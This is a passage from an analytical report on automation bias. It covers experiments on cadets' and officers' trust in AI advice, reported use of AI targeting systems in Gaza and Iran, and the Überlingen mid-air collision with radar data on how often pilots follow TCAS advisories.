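| Share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Share of right-advice trials, if half the advice was right | about 89% | about 90% |

Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, which should give about 524 easier trials with AI advice. The study has 516, so its total must cover nearly all of them, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The AI was right in about half of the 516, or 258. If cadets really rejected its advice in 229 of those, they turned down almost nine in ten correct recommendations.

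The study almost certainly overstates how often cadets rejected correct advice. The researchers counted advice as followed only when a participant switched answers, so they counted cadets who already agreed with the AI as rejecting it. In practice, cadets identified 77 percent of the planes correctly, so those who received correct advice had usually given the same answer already.

As a rough correction, suppose cadets' first answers were as good in the easier rounds as in practice. Then only about 60 of the 258 trials with right advice gave them a mistake to fix, and they fixed about 30. The other 30 or so, around 12 percent of the 258, would be genuine rejections. The time limit probably made first answers worse than in practice, so the true figure could be considerably higher, but it is very unlikely to be near 90 percent. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully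 separate distrust of the system from cadets' confidence in their first answers.

The same problem affects the figures for wrong advice, but there it makes the cadets look worse compared with the public. People whose first answer was wrong could not be misled by an AI that agreed with them, and the public started out wrong more often. Among people who began with the right answer, again estimated from practice scores, wrong advice misled cadets about 10 percent of the time and the public about 35 percent. The main finding therefore holds, and the gap may be larger than the published one.

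### Training, skill or timing

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Cadets scored almost twice as high as the public on AI knowledge, but they were also warier. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 7 percentage points, while the public agreed by a margin of 27 points. Yet cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to see many good uses for it. An army that wants its officers to use AI without overestimating it would probably want them to have similar attitudes.

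Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence. Kahn and colleagues did not test the same cadets before and after training or compare trained cadets with untrained ones, and they say they cannot prove that training made the difference. West Point also selects its students, who may have been more careful to begin with.

Skill is the most obvious alternative explanation. The public got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, and guessing would get about 50. Many of these participants must have been close to guessing, which would give them little reason to stand by their answers. The gap remains large after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, which counts against skill as the whole explanation. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, and cadets may have tried harder at a task that resembled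 their future work.

Another weakness is that the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In between, millions of people saw chatbots be confidently wrong. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying planes requires no knowledge of technology and that most people's understanding of AI is still shallow. This is convincing about people's ability to do the task, but less so about their trust in AI. The public also came from nine countries, and the model did not adjust for nationality. A survey of American students in 2025 would have been a much better comparison.

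The experiment did not measure omission errors. Every participant saw every plane and had to answer, so nobody could miss a threat because the software had failed to flag it. The advice was also wrong half the time, and an army would be unlikely to field a system that inaccurate. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when the automation was consistently very accurate. A cadet who resists advice from an unfamiliar source in a 12-minute survey may be less vigilant after six months with software that is nearly always right.

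Michael Horowitz, a co-author and former Pentagon official, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". He considers it a model for the rest of the armed forces.

### A little knowledge of AI

The 2022 survey was a study of how familiarity with AI affects deference. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the same airplane task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They suspected that people who know a little about AI would overestimate their understanding of it and so rely on it too much.

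Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. The chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the lowest scores, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the highest scores. They describe this as aversion among people with the least background, automation bias among people with a little more, and something closer to appropriate reliance among the most knowledgeable.

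Half the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake. A better measure is how often a switch after AI advice corrected an error rather than introducing one, which the researchers counted for participants who had done badly in practice. Among those with little AI background, only about half the switches were corrections, which is no better than switching at random if first answers were about half right. The share was almost 70 percent among those with the most AI background. Knowledge of AI was therefore associated with better use of its advice, as well as less use.

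The top of the curve is based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants got full marks on both knowledge questions. The average score on the whole index was 0.23 out of 1. The study also compares different people at one point in time and does not follow anyone as they learn. Still, its results suggest a risk for armies that plan to give everyone a short introduction to AI, which might move some soldiers from ignorance to overconfidence and make them more deferential.

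Skill mattered here too. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores, which makes the cadets' head start at West Point harder to dismiss. When both advisers had reputedly been tested extensively, people switched more often for the human. When neither had, they switched more often for the AI, perhaps because they expected a half-trained person to perform worse than half-trained software.

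### What officers say they trust

Cadets have never commanded anyone in a war. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) covers officers who have spent decades in uniform. Lushenko surveyed them in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many of the country's future generals and admirals. Nearly a hundred officers gave usable answers, according to *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's Modern War Institute article on the same survey.

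Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war. Nine features varied at random, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed, and who regulated it. This design, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature matters when people weigh several at once. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

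Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust, with the highest number lowering it by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 over moderate precision, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with control shared between human and machine. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Adoption of the same technology by China or Russia made no difference. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 percent from any strike system "without a human to hold accountable".

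Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. The results do show that senior officers set conditions on their trust that reflect what their profession teaches about civilians, mission and law. But the officers had no recommendation to accept or reject. They also knew from the description how many civilians would die, which an officer approving a real strike can only estimate.

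Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers may approve systems they don't trust. An officer who doubts a system may approve it anyway because a superior wants it in use. Rank could therefore produce deference even in officers who would score as skeptics on a survey.

In a follow-up survey in November 2023, Lushenko put the same questions to almost 500 members of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American colleges. The results were less encouraging than those from West Point. According to the Modern War Institute article, these cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed a lot to the mission.

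The two findings are compatible, because West Point cadets could be more careful than civilians of their age and still less careful than colonels. Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, suggested in an essay for the Modern War Institute that an inexperienced leader may defer more readily than "an old hand who damn well knows better". If he is right, experience in the job may matter at least as much as courses on AI.

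### Soldiers who paid the machine little attention

Two other experiments came closer to the decision to fire. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 Australian officer cadets to act as gunners operating a remote-controlled weapon. Each watched 12 short clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops. Their orders allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

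Neither the labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to how often cadets decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the software. The experiment, with only 81 participants, could also have missed a moderate effect. But the simplest explanation is that the cadets could see for themselves whether the stranger was carrying a rifle or a camera. An officer who approves a target from a database usually cannot see the target directly.

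The largest study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), is Israeli and describes two experiments with 2,015 military personnel, who used a replica of an AI system for selecting targets. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The gap was especially large when many civilians were at risk, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

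The researchers call the gap algorithm aversion, but preferring human sources is a mistake only if the AI is at least as reliable. More detail made people more willing to act on the AI's information, which is an improvement only if the information is good. The result still seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. Shereshevsky points out that legal and ethical scholars often make this assumption without testing it, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

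Survey participants have no queue of targets to clear and no commander pressing them to work faster. If soldiers in the same army did approve AI targets in seconds, the experiment makes it more likely that they did so because of their working conditions rather than a personal tendency to defer to machines.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the Israeli army used an AI system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other sites as targets, and another called Lavender to recommend people. Lavender gave every Gazan a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a Hamas militant, according to Responsible Statecraft's account of an investigation by *+972 Magazine*. Soldiers could then enter suspects' names into another program, "Where's Daddy", which alerted them when a suspect came home. The magazine's sources were people in the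 Israeli army.

A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, which a reader quotes under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), says that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks. It also mentions reports that many operators approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, which is enough time to do little more than confirm that a file is in order. At that pace, one person could get through the entire list in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

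Israeli officials reply that humans remain in the loop. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* describes the army's principle that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. War on the Rocks contrasts this position with accounts from whistleblowers, who say that review often became rubber-stamping. Both could be true, because a commander can make the final decision in 20 seconds. To tell whether the oversight was nominal, an outsider would need to know how many wrong names reviewers removed.

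Citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, Kahn and colleagues think the story that reviews took only seconds is probably incorrect. In their view, the way the army used Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders were prepared to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. They say this in a footnote and don't address the wider controversy, so it hardly settles the matter, but it draws attention to the choice of an acceptable confidence level, which comes before any review.

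People scored from 1 to 100 become targets only after somebody chooses a cutoff. A lower cutoff puts more people on the list, including more who do not belong there. On a list of 37,000 names, each percentage point of error means 370 people wrongly listed. A reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot change the cutoff and may have no evidence beyond what went into the score, so even a thoughtful reviewer with several minutes per file might approve nearly everything.

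The two accounts are therefore more compatible than they seem. A commander who accepts a certain error rate and wants many targets quickly has little reason to give reviewers more time. *+972* itself blamed a combination of AI and lax rules of engagement. Whether or not reviewers took 20 seconds, their superiors probably made the important choices about how many mistakes to tolerate.

### Maven in the war with Iran

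The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software. It combines intelligence from many sources and uses AI to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven before 2026 to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps did this with about 20 people, while the earlier cell had relied on more than 2,000 support staff. In the war with Iran, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took.

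O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. That averages one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about one every three minutes over the month. These intervals are not review times, because many teams worked at once and planners had probably chosen some targets long before the war. The public record does not establish how long a person typically spent checking a Maven recommendation or how often anyone rejected one.

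Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, officers far down the chain would have felt pressure to approve targets quickly, whatever they thought of AI, because their leaders believed that speed and scale win wars.

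The worst known error came on the first day, 28 February 2026, when a US strike hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, and the role of AI remained unresolved.

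Most public information about the inquiry comes from officials who spoke to reporters. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that names flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes, so the headline of this openly partisan newsletter claims too much. The staffing cuts had badly weakened the office responsible for protecting civilians. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target.

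ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that the Pentagon had received a warning about inaccurate data before the strike. An analyst had raised the problem, and nobody acted on it.

If these reports are accurate, the error at Minab differed from those at West Point, where a cadet who received wrong advice could look at the plane again. An officer whose satellite images were as out of date as the software's could study them for an hour and still see a military site. The officer needed the analyst's knowledge, which a busy targeting operation with fewer staff apparently failed to pass on. "Overreliance on AI" could mean that somebody approved a recommendation too readily, or that the organization had let software replace the analysts who used to do the checking. According to Erfan's summary, the AI was doing work that had taken human analysts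 hours, which suggests the second meaning.

David Petraeus, a retired general and former director of the CIA, has said he believes a human made the final decision. He is probably right, since US policy requires human judgment over the use of force. But an investigator would expect to find a human decision after either kind of failure, so it would be more useful to know what the person saw, how long they had, and whether they could have stopped the strike without having to justify the delay.

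*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased there after the US introduced AI to its targeting. This does not prove that AI caused the increase, because the number of strikes and the rules for approving them also affect how many civilians die.

### Biased operators and orders to trust

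Kahn and colleagues distinguish between operators who trust a system too much because of their own automation bias and operators who do so because a procedure requires it. Much of the debate about military AI overlooks this distinction. In the second case, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedure, and the operators may have no bias at all.

One way to tell whether the operator's judgment or the procedure was at fault is to imagine replacing the operator with someone more skeptical but equally obedient. The operator's judgment was at fault if the outcome would change, and the procedure was at fault if the new person would still have to approve the same target because of a quota, a time limit or a cutoff set by headquarters. The Army's Patriot training in 2003 falls somewhere between the two, because the Army taught crews a bias and then had them work under a policy that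 assumed it.

By this test, the wrong answers at West Point came from the participants' own judgment, since nobody ordered them to agree with the AI and they lost nothing by refusing. The reports about Lavender and Minab point more toward procedure, but the evidence is second-hand and incomplete. A leaked list of approvals would not settle the question, because it would look the same whether reviewers were biased toward the AI or were obeying orders.

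International policy has focused on the individual. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary commitments that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Under one clause, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what it can and cannot do. The aim is to help them make judgments that suit the situation and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias".

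This commitment is reasonable, and the West Point results give some reason to think such training could work. The clause usefully covers those who approve the use of AI as well as those who operate it, since a commander who understands error rates may choose a more careful cutoff. But it does not give a trained officer more time, newer satellite images or permission to miss a quota. A May 2025 draft from a United Nations group on autonomous weapons is broader. It calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias, which could include changes to staffing and procedure.

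Shereshevsky considers the number of targets a more serious danger than automation bias. The laws of war permit armies to attack lawful targets but do not oblige them to, and in the past armies spared many because they could not find or strike them all. Human analysts might identify 100 targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 in a day. Even if reviewers caught every error, an army could cause far more destruction without breaking the law.

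Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, have explored stricter limits on strikes that rely on such systems. The law could presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allow these strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical, and that an army bent on widespread destruction might pursue it without AI. But unlike training, such rules would bind the commanders who decide how many targets to approve and how much harm to accept.

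Researchers could test the effect of orders directly. Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with teams in which some participants are told to trust the AI more than it deserves. Adding a superior officer and a growing queue of targets would show whether cadets who resist bad advice when alone still resist it when doing so slows everyone down.

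## The Überlingen collision: pilots told to obey the machine over the controller

Critics of military AI fear orders to obey a machine, and airline pilots already work under one. When an airliner's collision avoidance system instructs them to climb or descend, they must do so at once, even if an air traffic controller has just told them the opposite. The rule followed the 2002 Überlingen collision, in which one crew obeyed the machine and the other obeyed the controller. The rule has good reasons behind it, but radar data suggest that pilots often respond late, weakly or not at all.

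### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, is rule-based software with no machine learning. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out their distance, direction and altitude. Every second it recalculates how soon each aircraft will come closest. Because it needs no equipment on the ground, it can catch a controller's mistake.

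The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident bureau's account of the 2002 collision, describes two stages of warning. At cruising altitude, a traffic advisory can come as early as 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach. A synthetic voice calls "traffic, traffic", and the pilots should look for the other plane but not yet maneuver. A resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend", can follow as early as 35 seconds before the closest approach. The pilot then has about five seconds to switch off the autopilot and start to climb or descend, usually at 1,500 feet per minute. A dial marks the right vertical speeds in green and the wrong ones in red.

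If both planes carry TCAS, their computers coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Neither crew sees the other's advisory. If the pilot told to climb descends instead, both planes are probably descending.

### Fifty seconds near Lake Constance

Shortly after 11:30 p.m. on 1 July 2002, two planes were approaching the German town of Überlingen at 36,000 feet on crossing courses. One was a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 with 60 passengers and nine crew, bound from Moscow to Barcelona. The other was a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots, bound from Bergamo to Brussels.

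A single controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft because his colleague was resting, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technical work that night had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him of the conflict about two and a half minutes ahead. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus toward another airport and struggling with a faulty telephone. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision and tried to call Zurich, but could not get through.

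| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend | The copilot is returning from the lavatory |
| 36 | The pilot begins to descend as TCAS calls "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the captain complies within seconds |
| 33 | The copilot says "It says climb"; the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | The descent continues |
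| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the instructor acknowledges it | The descent continues |
| 22 | The descent continues | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | The descent continues | The crew report a "TCAS descent", which the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb"; the copilot again says that it is telling them to climb | The descent continues |
| 0 | The planes collide at 34,890 feet | All 71 people aboard the two planes die |

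Thirty seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's pilot briefly pulled back on the control column, and the descent stopped getting steeper. He may have been reacting to TCAS or to the copilot, but the BFU thinks he was only adjusting a descent he had begun quickly. The controller then interrupted the crew's discussion with his second instruction. He also told them that the other plane was ahead to their right, when it was ahead to their left, so the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky.

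The controller did not know that the TCAS instruction contradicted his, because the system had no automatic link to the ground. He saw the Tupolev descending, thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus.

The planes would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed the controller, or if both had followed their collision-avoidance systems. The Tupolev had dropped about 1,100 feet by the time the planes' paths crossed, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If the Tupolev had climbed, as its system instructed, the Boeing would have passed below it.

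TCAS could reverse its advice, but only once the planes were more than 100 feet apart in altitude in the new direction. The two planes were descending almost together and never met the conditions for a reversal. When the Boeing's captain obeyed the TCAS order to increase his descent, the altitude gap shrank further. His equipment was working, and the BFU found that he and his copilot had reacted correctly.

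### What the Tupolev's crew had learned

The Tupolev's pilots were experienced, and on paper their TCAS training was more extensive than the Boeing crew's. The Russian program provided for 40 hours of theory and eight hours of practice aboard a plane on the ground. Everyone in the Tupolev's cockpit except the flight engineer had completed it and passed a test. The Boeing pilots had spent part of a day in a classroom, but they had also practiced responding to advisories in a simulator, and the captain had done so again a week before the accident.

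The Tupolev's airline had no access to a simulator with TCAS. Russia did not require the system, so the airline's pilots used it only on flights abroad. In the first half of 2002, the commander had made 12 such flights and the instructor had made four. Neither had received a real resolution advisory.

Simulator practice might have made the crew quicker to follow TCAS, but it would not necessarily have taught them what to do when a controller disagreed with it. The Boeing pilots' exercises did not cover that situation either, and the pilots did not face it that night because the controller had not told them to change altitude. Their obedience to TCAS is therefore weak evidence that they would have chosen it over a controller.

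The Tupolev's flight manual gave conflicting guidance. It described keeping a lookout and following controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. Another passage suggested that TCAS was for crews who had lost contact with controllers. A table listed the response to "climb, climb" under the heading "Recommendation to the crew". Yet the manual also prohibited any maneuver contrary to an advisory. A pilot who had read all of it could have justified obeying the controller's instruction to descend, even though doing so broke one of its rules.

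International guidance was not much clearer. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. It also warned against maneuvering opposite to an advisory, but put the warning in a volume of mostly technical specifications. European regulators had published a leaflet advising pilots to follow TCAS over a controller, but it did not bind either airline. In its guide, the manufacturer called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller came first. It also warned there that crews might hesitate to follow an advisory for "fear of later scrutiny by authorities".

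A Russian right-of-way rule also favored descending. When two planes were on a collision course at the same altitude, the pilot who saw the other on his left had to descend, and the pilot who saw it on his right had to climb. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left. The BFU does not list this rule among its possible reasons for the crew's decision, but the rule could have made the controller's instruction seem more natural.

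### The copilot in the back seat

Five men were in the Tupolev's cockpit. The commander, aged 52, was flying under supervision because the airline required two flights with an instructor before a pilot could command a flight to Barcelona. The instructor, aged 40, sat in the right-hand seat. He was the airline's chief pilot and, in the BFU's opinion, the pilot in command. The copilot, who would normally have been second in command, sat behind the commander with no assigned duties.

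The copilot was the only one who spoke up for following TCAS. He reported its first command, asked "Descend?" when the instructor sided with the controller, and repeated the command eight seconds before the collision. He never said that TCAS should take priority or told the pilot to stop descending. The BFU judged that he had not been assertive enough to make the instructor reconsider. It also described the authority gradient as steep when the instructor decided without consulting anyone.

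The instructor was qualified to teach crew resource management, which trains crews to work as a team and speak up, but the copilot had not yet taken the course. A junior colleague's hint may not be enough if only the senior person has learned to listen for it.

Timing may have mattered more than rank. The controller began speaking seven seconds before TCAS issued its command, and the plane was already starting to descend when the crew heard "climb". The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. If so, a small change in timing would have led the same crew, with the same training and chief pilot, to obey the machine.

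The BFU gives three possible reasons for the instructor's decision but could not tell which applied. He may have had great confidence in controllers, doubted that he was allowed to follow TCAS against their instructions, or not known that the other plane would normally receive the opposite command. The first two could reflect professional culture, while the third is a gap in knowledge that better training could have filled.

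Culture in the control room also mattered. In *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, a study for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates much of Europe's air traffic, Johnson (2004) argues that the German investigators paid too little attention to how managers had assessed the risks of the technical work beforehand. Swiss air traffic organizations had well-documented safety principles but lacked the experience and staff to put them into practice. They had also missed chances to learn from two earlier incidents. Better preparation could have let the controller separate the planes before TCAS issued any advisory.

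### The rule that followed

On 1 October 2002, before publishing its final report, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow resolution advisories, whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after the advisory. ICAO then rewrote its procedures along these lines. Pilots must follow an advisory immediately, even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not maneuver in the opposite direction.

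The Tupolev's instructor had to decide whether to believe the controller or the machine. Under the new rule, a pilot only has to decide whether following the machine would be dangerous, for example because the plane is about to stall or hit the ground.

The rule also depends on controllers. In 2002 they had to stop giving instructions to a plane once its pilot reported following an advisory, but the Zurich controller never heard the Boeing's report. In 2004 the BFU therefore asked ICAO to develop a way to send advisories to the ground automatically. It also recommended simulator or computer-based practice for Russian crews, including exercises in working together during an advisory.

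### How often pilots comply

Almost two decades after Überlingen, two EUROCONTROL specialists used radar recordings to check whether pilots followed TCAS resolution advisories. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) covers 12 months and more than nine million flight hours in the busy airspace of western and central Europe. Aircraft there transmit details of each advisory to radar stations, so the researchers could compare the command with the plane's movements.

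They found 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They could not judge 144 of these, which only told pilots to avoid certain vertical speeds, because the transmissions did not include the limits. By their stricter method, crews followed the advisory in 391 of the remaining 1,032 cases, or 38 percent. They classed another 34 percent as flown in the opposite direction.

Most of the third of crews recorded as doing the opposite of what TCAS told them comes from the way the strict method counts, so the figure is not good evidence that the rule is failing badly. The strict method compares the plane's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory with the speed that TCAS required. The more lenient method allows the pilot five seconds to react, followed by a gentle acceleration of a quarter of the force of gravity, and checks whether the pilot has made as much progress as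 those limits allow.

A pilot in level flight who hears "descend" must reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. This takes 3.1 seconds at the standard acceleration, or 8.1 seconds including the five-second reaction time. A textbook response can therefore miss the strict test's eight-second limit by a tenth of a second.

The problem is worse for planes that are already climbing or descending. About two-thirds of the advisories told crews to level off, usually because they were approaching their assigned altitude quickly with another plane 1,000 feet beyond it. A plane climbing at 2,100 feet per minute, a roughly typical rate, would still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute eight seconds into a textbook response. The strict method can count that as an opposite response because the plane is still going up. The lenient method counts a response as opposite only if the pilot has changed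 the vertical speed in the wrong direction.

| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) wrote in *What's Going On Up There?*, an article on the first edition of the study, that crews flew about 40 percent of level-off advisories in the opposite direction, increasing their vertical speed. The lenient method, which looks for this error, later found only one case among 759 level-off advisories. Most of the crews that had been counted as flying the opposite way were reducing their vertical speed, but not quickly enough to pass the test.

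The lenient figures are less reassuring for the 270 commands to climb or descend, the kind the crews received at Überlingen. Pilots followed only 31 percent of these and showed no response to 23 percent. Of the 38 crews flying level when the command came, two followed it, 11 responded too weakly, 24 did not respond and one did the opposite. Radar measures vertical speed imperfectly, so some of those 24 may have begun to react. But response time was measured from when the radar picked up the advisory, up to a few seconds after the pilots heard it, so if anything they had extra time.

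There is some evidence that compliance helps. By the strict count, planes that came close to each other after a command to descend were an average of 407 feet apart vertically when the crew followed the command and 60 feet apart when they did the opposite. With only four and two cases respectively, these averages show little more than that the system works in the expected direction.

### Why pilots hesitate

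The radar study did not investigate pilots' reasons. According to Michalski and Drozdowski, a significant number of pilots admitted in a 2017 survey that crews often don't follow advisories. Earlier monitoring had also found that pilots often failed to follow them correctly. Surveys can reveal reasons that radar data cannot, although pilots may not know why they hesitated or may not want to say.

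One plausible reason is that many level-off advisories look unnecessary. TCAS predicts collisions from the planes' positions and speeds and does not account for a pilot's plan to level off as the controller instructed, so it can sound an alarm even when the controller has separated the planes correctly. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots often delay their response until they reach their assigned altitude. This resembles the Copenhagen dispatchers' response to cardiac arrest alerts, most of which were false. The delay is understandable, but a pilot cannot be sure that the other plane will also level off at its assigned altitude.

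By the strict count, crews flying below 10,000 feet followed 27 percent of commands to climb or descend. Crews above 29,000 feet followed only 16 percent, though planes there close on each other faster and judging by eye is harder. These figures do not support another common explanation, that crews disregard commands mainly because pilots at low altitude can see the other plane and prefer to judge for themselves.

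Pilots also get very little practice with real advisories. Drozdowski and Michalski calculated that one occurred every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years. Simulator sessions help, but pilots in a simulator may expect an emergency.

To address the delay, Airbus has designed an autopilot function that flies the advisory itself, while the pilots monitor it and can take over. The plane therefore follows TCAS even if the pilot freezes, which it would not do with a conventional autopilot. Patriot's automatic mode also fired unless its operators intervened, though a needless climb does far less harm than a needless missile launch. The radar study does not separate planes with this function from those without it, so it can't show how much difference the function makes.

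### Does national culture explain it?

A Russian habit of obeying authority, whether the controller's or the chief pilot's, is an easy explanation for Überlingen, and some evidence suggests that nations differ in how their pilots approach automation. *National Culture and Flight Deck Automation* (Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt, 1997) reports a survey of 5,879 airline pilots in 12 nations on their attitudes to automation. Differences between nations were about four times as large as differences between airlines within a nation. Since the pilots did similar work, this suggests that the country pilots work in explains more of what they say about automation than their airline's culture does.

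The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins and his colleagues object that such surveys measure how people in a country talk about their work rather than what they do in a cockpit. Two pilots may fly the same way but answer differently because they have learned different ways of describing good conduct. Pilots who give the same answers may also behave differently under pressure. In Mosier's engine-fire experiment, pilots' questionnaire answers contradicted what they had just done in the simulator.

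The BFU thinks that the Tupolev's copilot probably understood TCAS well and believed that the crew should follow it. A survey might have recorded that he favored obeying TCAS, but it could not have predicted that he would be sitting behind the chief pilot with no official role when his opinion mattered.

Radar measures behavior directly, and it shows little difference between broad groups of countries. By the lenient count, planes registered in the countries of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency followed 55 percent of advisories, compared with 52 percent for planes registered elsewhere. The two groups showed no response to 23 and 22 percent, respectively, of commands to climb or descend. The comparison could still hide large differences between individual countries, because each group mixes many nationalities, a plane's registration doesn't reveal where its pilots come from, and only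 27 of those commands went to planes registered elsewhere.

The type of operation seems to matter more. Airline crews showed no response to 15 percent of commands to climb or descend, compared with 38 percent for business aircraft crews. Airlines may train and monitor their pilots more closely, which would be an effect of professional culture, but the two groups also fly different aircraft on different kinds of trips.

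Differences between aircraft can look like differences in crew discipline. By the strict count, crews of Embraer regional jets followed 66 percent of level-off advisories and crews of the Airbus A320 family only 41 percent. By the lenient count, which allows for how fast the plane was moving when the advisory came, the figures were 76 and 73 percent. An airline that ranked its crews by the strict figures might retrain pilots who scored low mainly because their planes were climbing quickly.

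Überlingen is better evidence for the influence of rules, training and rank within one cockpit than for the influence of national character. The crew's manual favored the controller, the pilots had never practiced following TCAS, and the most senior man decided quickly. A crew from another country might have done the same in those circumstances.

### When obedience is the better policy

The rule adopted after Überlingen requires pilots to defer to TCAS, which is reasonable because their own judgment adds so little. The two planes were closing at about 365 meters per second in the dark. Each crew had seen the other plane's lights, but neither could judge its altitude or path well enough to avoid it.

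The pilots also had little time to weigh competing advice. The controller needed almost eight seconds to say his first instruction, and he could speak to only one crew at a time. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds from the advisory to the collision, and less than that to climb clear, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* had about four minutes to make sense of conflicting information and still misjudged the situation.

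TCAS is easier to trust than Patriot because its task is much narrower. It advises pilots to climb, descend or keep their vertical speed within certain limits, and does not have to identify an enemy. It follows fixed rules, so engineers can replay an encounter and test what it would have advised. Following a mistaken advisory usually moves a plane a few hundred feet from its assigned altitude and causes some disruption for controllers, although an excessive maneuver can create a conflict with a third plane.

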